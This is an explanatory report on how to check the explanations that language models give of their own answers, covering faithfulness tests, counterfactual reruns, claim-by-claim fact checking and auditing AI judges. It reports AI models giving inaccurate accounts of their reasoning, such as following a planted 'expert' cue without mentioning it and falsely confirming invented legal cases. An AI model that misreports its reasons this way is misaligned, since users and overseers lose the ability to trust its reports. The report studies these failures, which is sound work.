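# Checking the explanations that generative AI gives of its own answers

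## What an explanation claims and what could check it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt. The systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing. People ask these systems medical, legal and technical questions, and they often want reasons along with the answer. A *rationale* is a natural-language statement of the reasons for an answer. A *self-explanation* is a rationale written by the same model that gave the answer.

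Self-explanations are easy to obtain and read, but they are model output like any other, so they can contain mistakes, including mistakes about the model itself. Such mistakes matter most where a decision affects someone's life. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), traces part of the demand for explanations to laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's data protection regulation. A person who is refused a loan needs the actual reasons for the refusal, and a well-written self-explanation may not give them.

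This report covers rationales written as text. It discusses image generators and other systems only where a method for checking text also applies to them.

### How a model writes an answer and a reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software selects one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. As Raschka explains in a guide to this loop, each round adds exactly one token, and token t+1 cannot be generated before token t. A token can therefore depend only on the text before it.

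Reasons can come on either side of the answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the name "reasoning systems" for AI systems that developers train to work in this way. A user can also request an explanation once the answer is there. With q for the question, c for the chain of thought, a for the answer and e for the later explanation, the two orders look like this:

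- Chain of thought first: the model draws c from p(c | q), then a from p(a | q, c).
- Explanation afterwards: the model draws a from p(a | q), then e from p(e | q, a).

In the first order, the model conditions on the reasoning text c when it produces the answer, so c could have helped to produce it. It may not have, since a model can write a page of reasoning and then give the answer it would have given anyway. In the second order, e comes after a and so cannot have influenced it. It can still be an accurate report, but it comes from a later run of the network, with the answer already in the text. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees that this run uses whatever drove the answer. It could instead produce a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

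Users of commercial systems often cannot read a model's raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the visible reasoning is a summary written by a different model and that no setting returns the raw text. Many Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar restriction for the o3 and o4-mini models, whose reasoning reaches users only as a summary. An outsider checking whether the reasoning produced the answer may therefore have to start from a paraphrase of it.

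### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what produced the model's answer. Later work commonly takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept conflating the two. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right and whether the facts offered in its support are true. Phillips and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions. They call an explanation "meaningful" when its audience understands it, and they separate "explanation accuracy" (whether it reflects the system's process) from "decision accuracy" (whether the system's judgment is right). "Meaningful" matches plausibility only loosely, because a reader can understand an explanation without finding it convincing.

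*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that research on hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content, often uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to describe output that stays true to the user's input. A summary can be faithful to its source document in this sense even when the model's account of how it chose the main points is wrong.

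Each of the three properties can hold without the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a good example for plausibility, a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained how this fitted every line, saying for example that the cube is white but looks dark in coffee and that people keep it on a high shelf. A reasoning system found the right answer, a coffee bean, after trying a pencil and a candle, but its explanation was less tidy. One sentence in its chain of thought is muddled and offers, as a point in favour of the pencil and the candle, what reads like a point against them.

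Correct answers can come with unfaithful reasons. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. In its example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. If it learned the answer in training, it can write "Berlin" and then attach a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model did not use the document to produce it. The model might also attach a document that merely contains the word "Berlin". The answer is still right, but the citation is unfaithful and will not convince anyone who opens it.

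Training a model to give better answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained to reach verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from on four datasets. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no measurable change in how often the agents attached citations after the fact, and in the twelfth the trained agent did slightly worse. Correctness and faithfulness also differ in systems that combine vision and language. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

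An explanation can also fail on both counts. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. Such planted text is called a *cue*. With the cue, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than without it. Yet in their explanations, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8 percent of items, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

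Faithfulness on its own is rarer in practice but easy to imagine. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can make a wrong prediction and faithfully explain the reasoning behind it. Suppose a program adds two points of heart risk for every vowel in a patient's surname. A sentence stating that rule would be completely faithful, but no doctor would find it convincing, and the predictions would be worthless.

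Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings instead measure plausibility, which varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) even includes the listener's prior beliefs in its definition of a good explanation.

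One explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own decision changed. Prompting that guided the edits with a rationale produced smaller edits that were closer to what people regard as the relevant evidence, but these edits were less faithful, meaning they changed the decision less often. More encouragingly, the study found that larger models produced more faithful edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 18 models, that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do.

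It makes sense, then, to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will always diverge from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe the decision process directly, so they have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

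### Two meanings of "verifiable explanation"

A "verifiable explanation" can mean one that helps a reader verify the *answer*, or one whose *own statements* somebody can verify. The literature uses both meanings, sometimes within a few lines of each other.

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of the field, lists verifiability among eight new or newly important requirements for explanations of generative AI. Schneider's short definition says that an explanation "should support verification of AI outputs", because language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, and users need some way to catch the errors. The longer discussion covers explanations that themselves cannot be verified. A reader who has to take such an explanation on trust may reject a correct answer because the explanation is bad, or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Schneider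 is also concerned with how much effort checking takes. Fok and Weld's theory ties the usefulness of explanations to whether they help people verify an answer.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned the answer-checking sense into a measurement. A rater judges whether an answer is right, once from the answer alone and once with the model's justification. The researchers sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the justification was right. In each group they compute the share of correct verdicts with the justification, and the score is the plain average of the four shares:

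v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

FP stands for wrong answers the rater accepted, TN for wrong answers the rater rejected, FN for right answers the rater rejected and TP for right answers the rater accepted. Because the weights are equal, a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores only 0.5, the level of chance, despite also being right 90 percent of the time.

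The results give little reason to think that better models give more useful justifications. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have among the lowest scores, and the gap came mostly from wrong answers. For one model on school arithmetic problems, the share of correct verdicts in the FP group fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training that tuned its responses to human preferences. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made bad justifications more fluent and so removed the signs of error. Other language models gave most of these verdicts. Justifications also did not help the 19 students in a smaller test, whose accuracy was 0.836 without them and 0.809 with them.

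None of this measures faithfulness, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly set that question aside. They had to, because an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful, as an imaginary system in Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its output, but it picks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs.

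*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines the second meaning. A claim about a model is verifiable if there is a method for determining whether it accurately describes the model's behaviour, and if the intended audience accepts that method as adequate. The method may be a mathematical derivation, an experiment, a logical deduction or a computation. An explanation then consists of a hypothesis about what some part of the model does and evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. For example, a patient can follow the hypothesis that beta-blockers calm performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while a pharmacologist can examine the trials behind it.

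A claim that is verifiable in this sense can still be false, and a check will then expose it. A verifiable claim also may not be useful. Merry and colleagues discuss a regression formula with 10,000 inputs, in which anyone can confirm each coefficient but hardly anyone could form an overall picture of the model. They also point out that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world.

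Merry and colleagues' framework allows anyone or anything to write the explanation. They used generative AI to draft their main example, then checked the draft by hand against the original publications. It seems right to treat a model's explanation of itself the same way, as a set of hypotheses that need evidence from another source.

### External checks

The definition lets the audience choose the method, so a user might accept the model's own assurance as adequate. An *external check* is stricter. It is a test that could show the explanation to be false, and its result does not come from the model that gave the explanation.

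Asking the model "Are you sure that was the reason?" does not count as a check, because the model generates its reply by the same token-by-token process, now with the earlier explanation as part of its input. If the reply agrees, the user has found *self-consistency*, agreement among a model's own outputs, which can hold even when all of them are wrong about the cause. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further, arguing that such outputs are not explanations at all because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the prediction.

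A tester can still change one detail of the question, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The evidence is then the model's behaviour under a condition the tester chose, not its explanation of that behaviour.

### A worked example

The following example is constructed. A doctor gives a language model the notes on a male patient, and the model returns this text:

> This patient probably has heart disease. The cardiology guideline places men over 65 in the high-risk group. I looked the guideline up before answering. The patient is 67, so he belongs to that group and therefore probably has heart disease. His age was the deciding factor.

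The passage combines four kinds of claims in what reads as one argument, and evidence that refutes one kind may be irrelevant to another.

| Kind of claim | In the example | Evidence that could refute it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | The guideline has a threshold of 65 for men; the patient is 67 | A guideline without that threshold; a different date of birth in the notes | Public sources, and here the patient's notes |
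| Actions | The model looked the guideline up before answering | A complete log with no such lookup, or with one that came after the answer | Logs of the system's activity |
| Inferences | A man in the high-risk group probably has heart disease | A case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false | The text itself; for harder arguments, a program or proof checker |
| Causes | The patient's age decided the prediction | The same prediction after a change of age, with all else equal | The ability to query the model; its weights, for claims about internal steps |

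The doctor can open the guideline and check whether it gives the threshold. If it does, the citation is correct. As with the document about Berlin, that doesn't show whether anything in the guideline influenced the prediction.

The claim to have looked it up has to be checked against a different record. Schneider explains that when a chatbot searches the web, a separate orchestration program performs the search and pastes the results into the model's prompt, so evidence of a lookup is in the software around the model. A developer who uses Anthropic's interface, for instance, receives tool calls as entries separate from the model's prose and can compare the two, but a doctor who sees only the finished text can't. A missing entry shows that no lookup took place only if the log is complete.

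The conclusion does not follow from the premises, and a reader can see this without access to the model. Suppose that "high risk" in the guideline means a one-in-five chance of heart disease within ten years. Then every premise can be true of a healthy man, and most men in the group will be healthy. Even if the explanation gave a valid argument, that would not show that the model had relied on it.

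The claim about age is the hardest of the four to check, though for some models it would be easy. Merry and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a statistical formula that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors, and anyone can calculate from the coefficient for age that each additional year raises the risk by roughly 7 to 8 percent. Densely connected neural networks have no such coefficient. Merry and colleagues calculate that even a toy network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so about 1.4 × 10^101 subsets of connections that might form a meaningful part. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

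The doctor can change the patient's age to 40, leave the rest of the notes alone, and run the model again. If it still predicts heart disease, age did not decide the prediction. If the prediction changes, age made a difference, though the guideline may have played no part. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that identical inputs can give different outputs and that even a missing comma can alter an answer, so the doctor needs to run each version several times and try some harmless edits for comparison.

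Checking claims about steps inside the model requires even more access. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network transforms its input. With the weights, a researcher can record the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state at particular points in the computation, and can alter the activations to see what happens to the output. But Eftekharizadeh cautions that a network can contain easily recoverable information that it did not use for the answer. Outsiders can seldom make these checks on the most widely used commercial systems because, as Schneider notes, neither users nor independent researchers have access to the models' internals or training data.

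## Why a model's own account cannot vouch for itself

The doctor in the heart-disease example could ask the model whether age really was the deciding factor. A yes would add little evidence, because of how models run, how developers train them, and how one error tends to spread through everything a model writes. The explanation could still be true, but the doctor needs some reason to believe it besides the model's own account.

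### A separate run of the network

Sarkar argues that if a model has no access to facts about its structure, training data or weights while it explains its own output, the explanation cannot reflect those facts at all. The explanation comes from another run of the model, which does not go back over the calculation that led to the output. Sarkar contrasts it with a "mechanismal" explanation, which does represent such facts. SHAP, a method that calculates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, produces explanations of this kind.

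When a single prompt asks for both an answer and the reasons for it, the request for reasons may affect or even improve the answer, but the explanation is still ordinary predicted text. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the output it is about.

The explanation E could depend on what produced the answer O. Most language models are transformers, which can use stored results from earlier tokens when computing each new one. Some of the intermediate results behind O are therefore still available when the model writes E. Even if the software discards them, the same weights will process the same text and recompute much the same results. There is also some evidence that models can accurately describe some of their own tendencies. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to be risk-seeking could report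 that tendency with no hint of it in the prompt.

Sarkar's title, *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, therefore claims too much if it means that they never could. The paper's own claim is narrower. It rests on experiments and is limited to models "at present", and the paper mentions one study in which models' own rankings of important inputs did about as well as an established mechanismal method. A model may describe its own processing correctly, but the fact that it has written a description is no evidence that the description is correct.

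### Training for explanations that people like

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies. A rater can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the true cause of the answer. A rater choosing between a faithful explanation and one that gives a more respectable cause has no reason to prefer the faithful one. Training on these ratings therefore pushes the model towards giving reasons that people find good.

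The nearest evidence for this comes from classification tasks. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain their previous outputs, either by picking out the parts of the input that mattered or by writing a changed input that would have led to a different output. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision processes. Randl and colleagues suggest that when a model picks out the important parts of an input, it is guessing based on its training data. This would be expected if training favours plausibility, but the study did not compare training methods, so it cannot show why the explanations differed from the decision processes. Zhu and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training and found that its justifications became worse at exposing wrong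 answers, but they did not measure faithfulness.

A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, shows more clearly how a text can meet its training target without being a true description. One copy of a model turns an activation into a few lines of English, and a second copy turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what it does, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. They see the same problem in chains of thought, where training pairs text with a process and people treat the text as a report on that process.

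Training need not have this effect. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an emerging line of work that optimises models so that explanations of them become faithful. Such training needs a measure of faithfulness, and the model's own assurance cannot serve as that measure. Madsen and colleagues also urge caution about models that produce a prediction and an explanation together, because researchers have assumed before that explanations were faithful. Some used attention weights, the numbers a network uses to combine parts of its input, to show which words mattered, and later work found that these weights could mislead.

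### Errors that reach the answer and the review together

In 2023, two New York lawyers became widely known for a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Sarkar points out the less well-known fact that one of the lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether one of them was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also confirmed the other cases. Presumably the model had no sources to consult either when it invented the cases or when it confirmed them.

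Bayes' rule shows how little such a confirmation can be worth. Let H be the hypothesis that a claim is true, and let R be the event that the model confirms the claim when someone asks:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

The last fraction is the review's contribution. Suppose a model confirms 95 percent of its true claims and 90 percent of its false ones. The fraction is then about 1.06, and a confirmation raises a 50 percent chance that a claim is true to only 51 percent. Asking five times does not multiply the effect, because whatever produced the first confirmation will tend to produce the others. Now suppose a search of a legal database finds 99 percent of real cases and returns a false match for 1 percent of invented ones. One match raises a 50 percent chance that a case is real to 99 percent.

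The court case is a single anecdote, and these figures are invented. A review can be useful even if it shares a source with the answer. If a model confirmed only 20 percent of its false claims, a confirmation would raise an even chance that a claim is true to 83 percent. But a user cannot learn the 20 percent figure by asking the model. Somebody has to measure it by checking how often the model confirms claims they already know to be false.

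### Faithfulness tests that measure consistency

Researchers have devised tests of faithfulness that go beyond asking the model again. They add words to a question, suggest an answer in the prompt, or put a mistake into the chain of thought, then check how the output changes and what the explanation mentions. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure only self-consistency, because their only evidence is outputs, whereas faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and the process inside the model. The outputs could fit together even if the parts of the network that produce the answer and the explanation shared no parameters, and a model that used the same parameters for both could still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for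 faithfulness but not sufficient.

They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, which nobody had done before. The tests gave widely different results for the same models and data. When two tests conflict, at most one can be right about faithfulness, so a score from a single test deserves some suspicion. Models tuned for chat were more self-consistent than their base versions, but the comparison didn't show whether model size has an effect.

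This criticism is valid but limited, because "self-consistency" here covers different kinds of check. Asking the model again only produces another statement, while changing the patient's age tests the statement against the model's behaviour. Tests of the second kind can refute a self-explanation without examining the network's internals, but they cannot prove one, because a different internal process might have passed the same test.

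Parcalabescu and Frank's own remedy, CC-SHAP, avoids editing the input by hand. It asks whether the parts of the input that contributed to the answer also contributed to the explanation. The method builds on the Shapley value, which for token j in an input of n tokens is:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all subsets of the tokens other than j, and v(S) is the probability the model assigns to its output when given only the tokens in S. The formula averages the difference that token j makes to this probability over every order in which the tokens could be added.

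In a constructed case, a model is given a patient's age and his smoking. It puts the probability of heart disease at 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with age alone, 0.4 with smoking alone, and 0.8 with both. Age adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The value for smoking is 0.25, and the two add up to the full rise of 0.6. Age therefore accounts for 58 percent of the rise. CC-SHAP repeats the calculation for each token of the explanation and measures how closely the two sets of contributions match. If the explanation depended mostly on smoking, the match would be poor. The number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample.

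Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency at the level of the input, and a small step towards something better. They do not claim that it measures faithfulness. Two computations can give the same weight to the same words but use them differently, so an unfaithful explanation could score well. It is also doubtful that a faithful explanation must score well, though Parcalabescu and Frank treat a similar pattern of contributions as a necessary condition. For example, "I took no account of his smoking" may be true if the word "smoking" did not affect the answer, yet a model could hardly write that explanation without drawing on the word. The calculation also needs token probabilities from many runs, which a user with only a chat window cannot obtain.

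### Mistaken self-report in people

Psychologists met a similar problem long before language models. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which the experimenters knew what had influenced people's behaviour and asked them to explain it. In one study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer asked about it directly.

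In another experiment, from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. When they ran out of ideas, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questions. Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

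People also named causes that had no effect. In a study of 90 students who watched a documentary, some heard a power saw outside the room, and 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in such situations do not consult a memory of what went on in their minds. They judge which causes would plausibly lead to the response, using theories that anyone in their culture might share. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows gives this idea its best support. Women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview. They judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had influenced them. Other women, the observers, never saw the application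 and only estimated how such details would affect their judgment. The correlations were as follows:

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' estimates | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Participants correctly identified what affected their judgments of intelligence, where common opinion about the causes happens to be correct, and the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgments, the two groups still largely agreed, but their accounts barely matched the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

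These comparisons concern groups, so they seldom show that a particular person gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed over the rejected face, and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26 percent.

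Most participants explained a choice that they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, though some described the face they had really chosen. Explanations given after a swap were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart by these qualities. The record of the original choice exposed the false reasons. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 percent believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

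These findings show that people can give fluent and sincere reasons that come from general knowledge about which causes are plausible. They prove nothing directly about language models, which do not work like human brains. But language models learn a great deal of such knowledge from human writing, which no doubt includes many explanations of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

### What people can report accurately

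The psychological evidence has had critics from the start. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's thesis as stated, that the pair had not defined the processes people supposedly cannot report, and that their statistical tests were unsuitable. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found clear signs that participants did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of whether they ever do. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants' ideas of what the experimenter expected could have shaped the results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, while the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding.

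*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) distinguishes information that people can report from information that they have to infer. People can report what they are attending to, or what they attended to recently and still remember. When asked why they acted as they did, they may never have attended to the answer, and then they have to infer it. Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review required this kind of inference. A participant who has just taken more electric shock than average cannot remember why, because the participant never made a comparison with the average. The experimenters also often asked too late, or in words that encouraged participants to theorize instead of remember.

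People did much better when they were asked better questions. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting study in which participants gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. They also explain why a specific report deserves more weight than a vague one. A person who says only that they used intermediate goals to solve a problem might be guessing. Guessing is less likely if they name the goals and those goals match other evidence of how they solved the problem.

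Modern methods have produced stronger evidence of self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each with nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which made their task easy, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Accurate self-reports can come from inference or from everyday theories about the mind, as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains, so Morris and colleagues paid other people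 to infer the weights after seeing every choice a participant had made. The participants were more accurate about themselves than these observers were, so they appear to have had information that the choices did not reveal.

People seem to have real but patchy knowledge of why they choose as they do. The distinction between attending and explaining is harder to apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model attending to something in Ericsson and Simon's sense. It still makes sense to separate "I considered the guideline" from "the guideline decided my answer", because the second is a stronger claim and the kind that people most often get wrong.

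### What a self-explanation is worth

Unreliable explanations can still be useful. Sarkar says that exoplanations can help a user to question an output, and that a user who receives a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the model arrived at it. Randl and colleagues show how to make unreliable explanations usable. The changed inputs that their models wrote as explanations often failed to change the output. So they had a model write many candidates, ran it on each, and kept those that changed the output, which meant that the evidence came from the reruns and not from the model's own account. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

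An omission also does not show that the model had no access to the cause. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly, and that some other influence may have mattered more, in which case participants were right to name it. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nobody should expect a model to mention a planted cue it did not recognise. A model could also register a cue and leave it out because training has discouraged such admissions. When Eftekharizadeh's models followed the "domain expert" but rarely gave the expert as their reason, the omissions showed that the explanations were incomplete, but not why. In all these cases, an explanation that omits the real reason is equally useless to a person who has been refused a loan.

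A model's explanation of its own answer is a hypothesis about the model, and the weight it deserves depends on how often explanations of the same kind have proved right when checked by other means. Suppose testers have changed the ages in many patient records and know in which cases age decided the model's prediction. If the model named age in 80 percent of those cases but also in 60 percent of the others, then by Bayes' rule its naming age multiplies the odds that age was decisive by 1.33, which raises an even chance to 57 percent. If it named age in only 8 percent of the other cases, the factor is 10 and the chance rises to 91 percent. The explanation reads the same in both situations, so a doctor needs the testers' record to know which figure applies.

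A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The women in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment explained their judgments of an applicant's intelligence almost perfectly but, minutes later, were wrong about what had made them like the applicant. The record also needs to be compared with how accurately an observer could name the same causes from the question and answer alone. If the observer would do just as well, the model's explanation, even when correct, adds nothing to what the observer could have told the user.

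## Checking stated facts, cited sources and reported actions

Outside evidence is easiest to find for the facts, citations and actions in a self-explanation. A person can check whether a guideline has a threshold of 65, or whether a program ran, without knowing how the model works. But the checking usually relies on software, often another language model, which also makes mistakes.

### Checking facts one statement at a time

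An explanation can mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual alternative. One model splits each sentence into smaller claims. For each claim, a retrieval program searches a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or the web, for a few passages of evidence. A verifier then labels each claim by comparing it with the evidence, and the combined labels give a score for the whole text.

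The search should start from the claim and ignore the documents the model cited. Otherwise a model that repeats an error from an unreliable page will pass a check against that page.

Splitting an explanation into claims requires rules. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the splitting model to make each claim checkable on its own, to keep dates, quantities, names and negations intact, and to divide a sentence wherever one part could be true and another false. For example, the statement "the guideline, revised in 2021, places men over 65 in the high-risk group, but not women" contains three claims: the date of the revision, the rule for men and the rule for women.

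*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text can score differently if a model divides it into a different number of claims. A sentence with one true half and one false half scores 50 percent, but if the splitter turns the true half into four claims, the score rises to 80 percent. A splitter can also alter a claim. If an explanation gives the threshold as 60 and the splitter writes 65, the verifier will approve a statement that the explanation never made. Such alterations seem to be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 responses they came from, and found one factual error and 13 claims that made no sense without the surrounding text.

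*EvoTrustRAG* gives each claim one of three labels. A claim is "supported" if the evidence implies it, including its numbers and time period, and "contradicted" if the evidence supports an incompatible value or the opposite claim. Otherwise it is labelled "not enough information". Some pipelines use only "supported" and "not supported", which groups refuted claims with those for which the search found nothing. A doctor should reject an explanation that gets a guideline's threshold wrong, but if the search failed to find the guideline, the doctor should look for it elsewhere.

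A "supported" label is also only as reliable as its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks medical answers claim by claim against authoritative documents instead of the open web.

### Auditing the judge

The verifier is usually a language model, which researchers call a *judge*. To find out how far to trust it, they have people label a sample of the same claims. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, did this for 50 sentences from AI-written research reports. Two people classified each sentence by whether it had an error and of what kind, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the people for 76 percent of the sentences. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa allows for that:

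κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.62, which implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37 percent of the sentences. The kappa between the two people was 0.71, so the judge was only somewhat less reliable than a person.

Other audits have produced similar or better results. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that an automated judge agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88 percent of the time.

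Human labels can also correct an average. Suppose they show that a judge accepts 95 percent of supported claims and 20 percent of unsupported ones. If s is the true share of supported claims and m is the share that the judge accepts, then

m = 0.95s + 0.20(1 − s), so s = (m − 0.20) / 0.75

If this judge accepts half of all claims, the true share is 40 percent. The correction works for totals but does not show which of the judge's labels are wrong.

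### When the judge resembles the model

A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent.

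Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

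Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge to grade other models, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. A judge that checks facts against retrieved evidence should do better, but only if it follows the evidence when that conflicts with what it learned in training.

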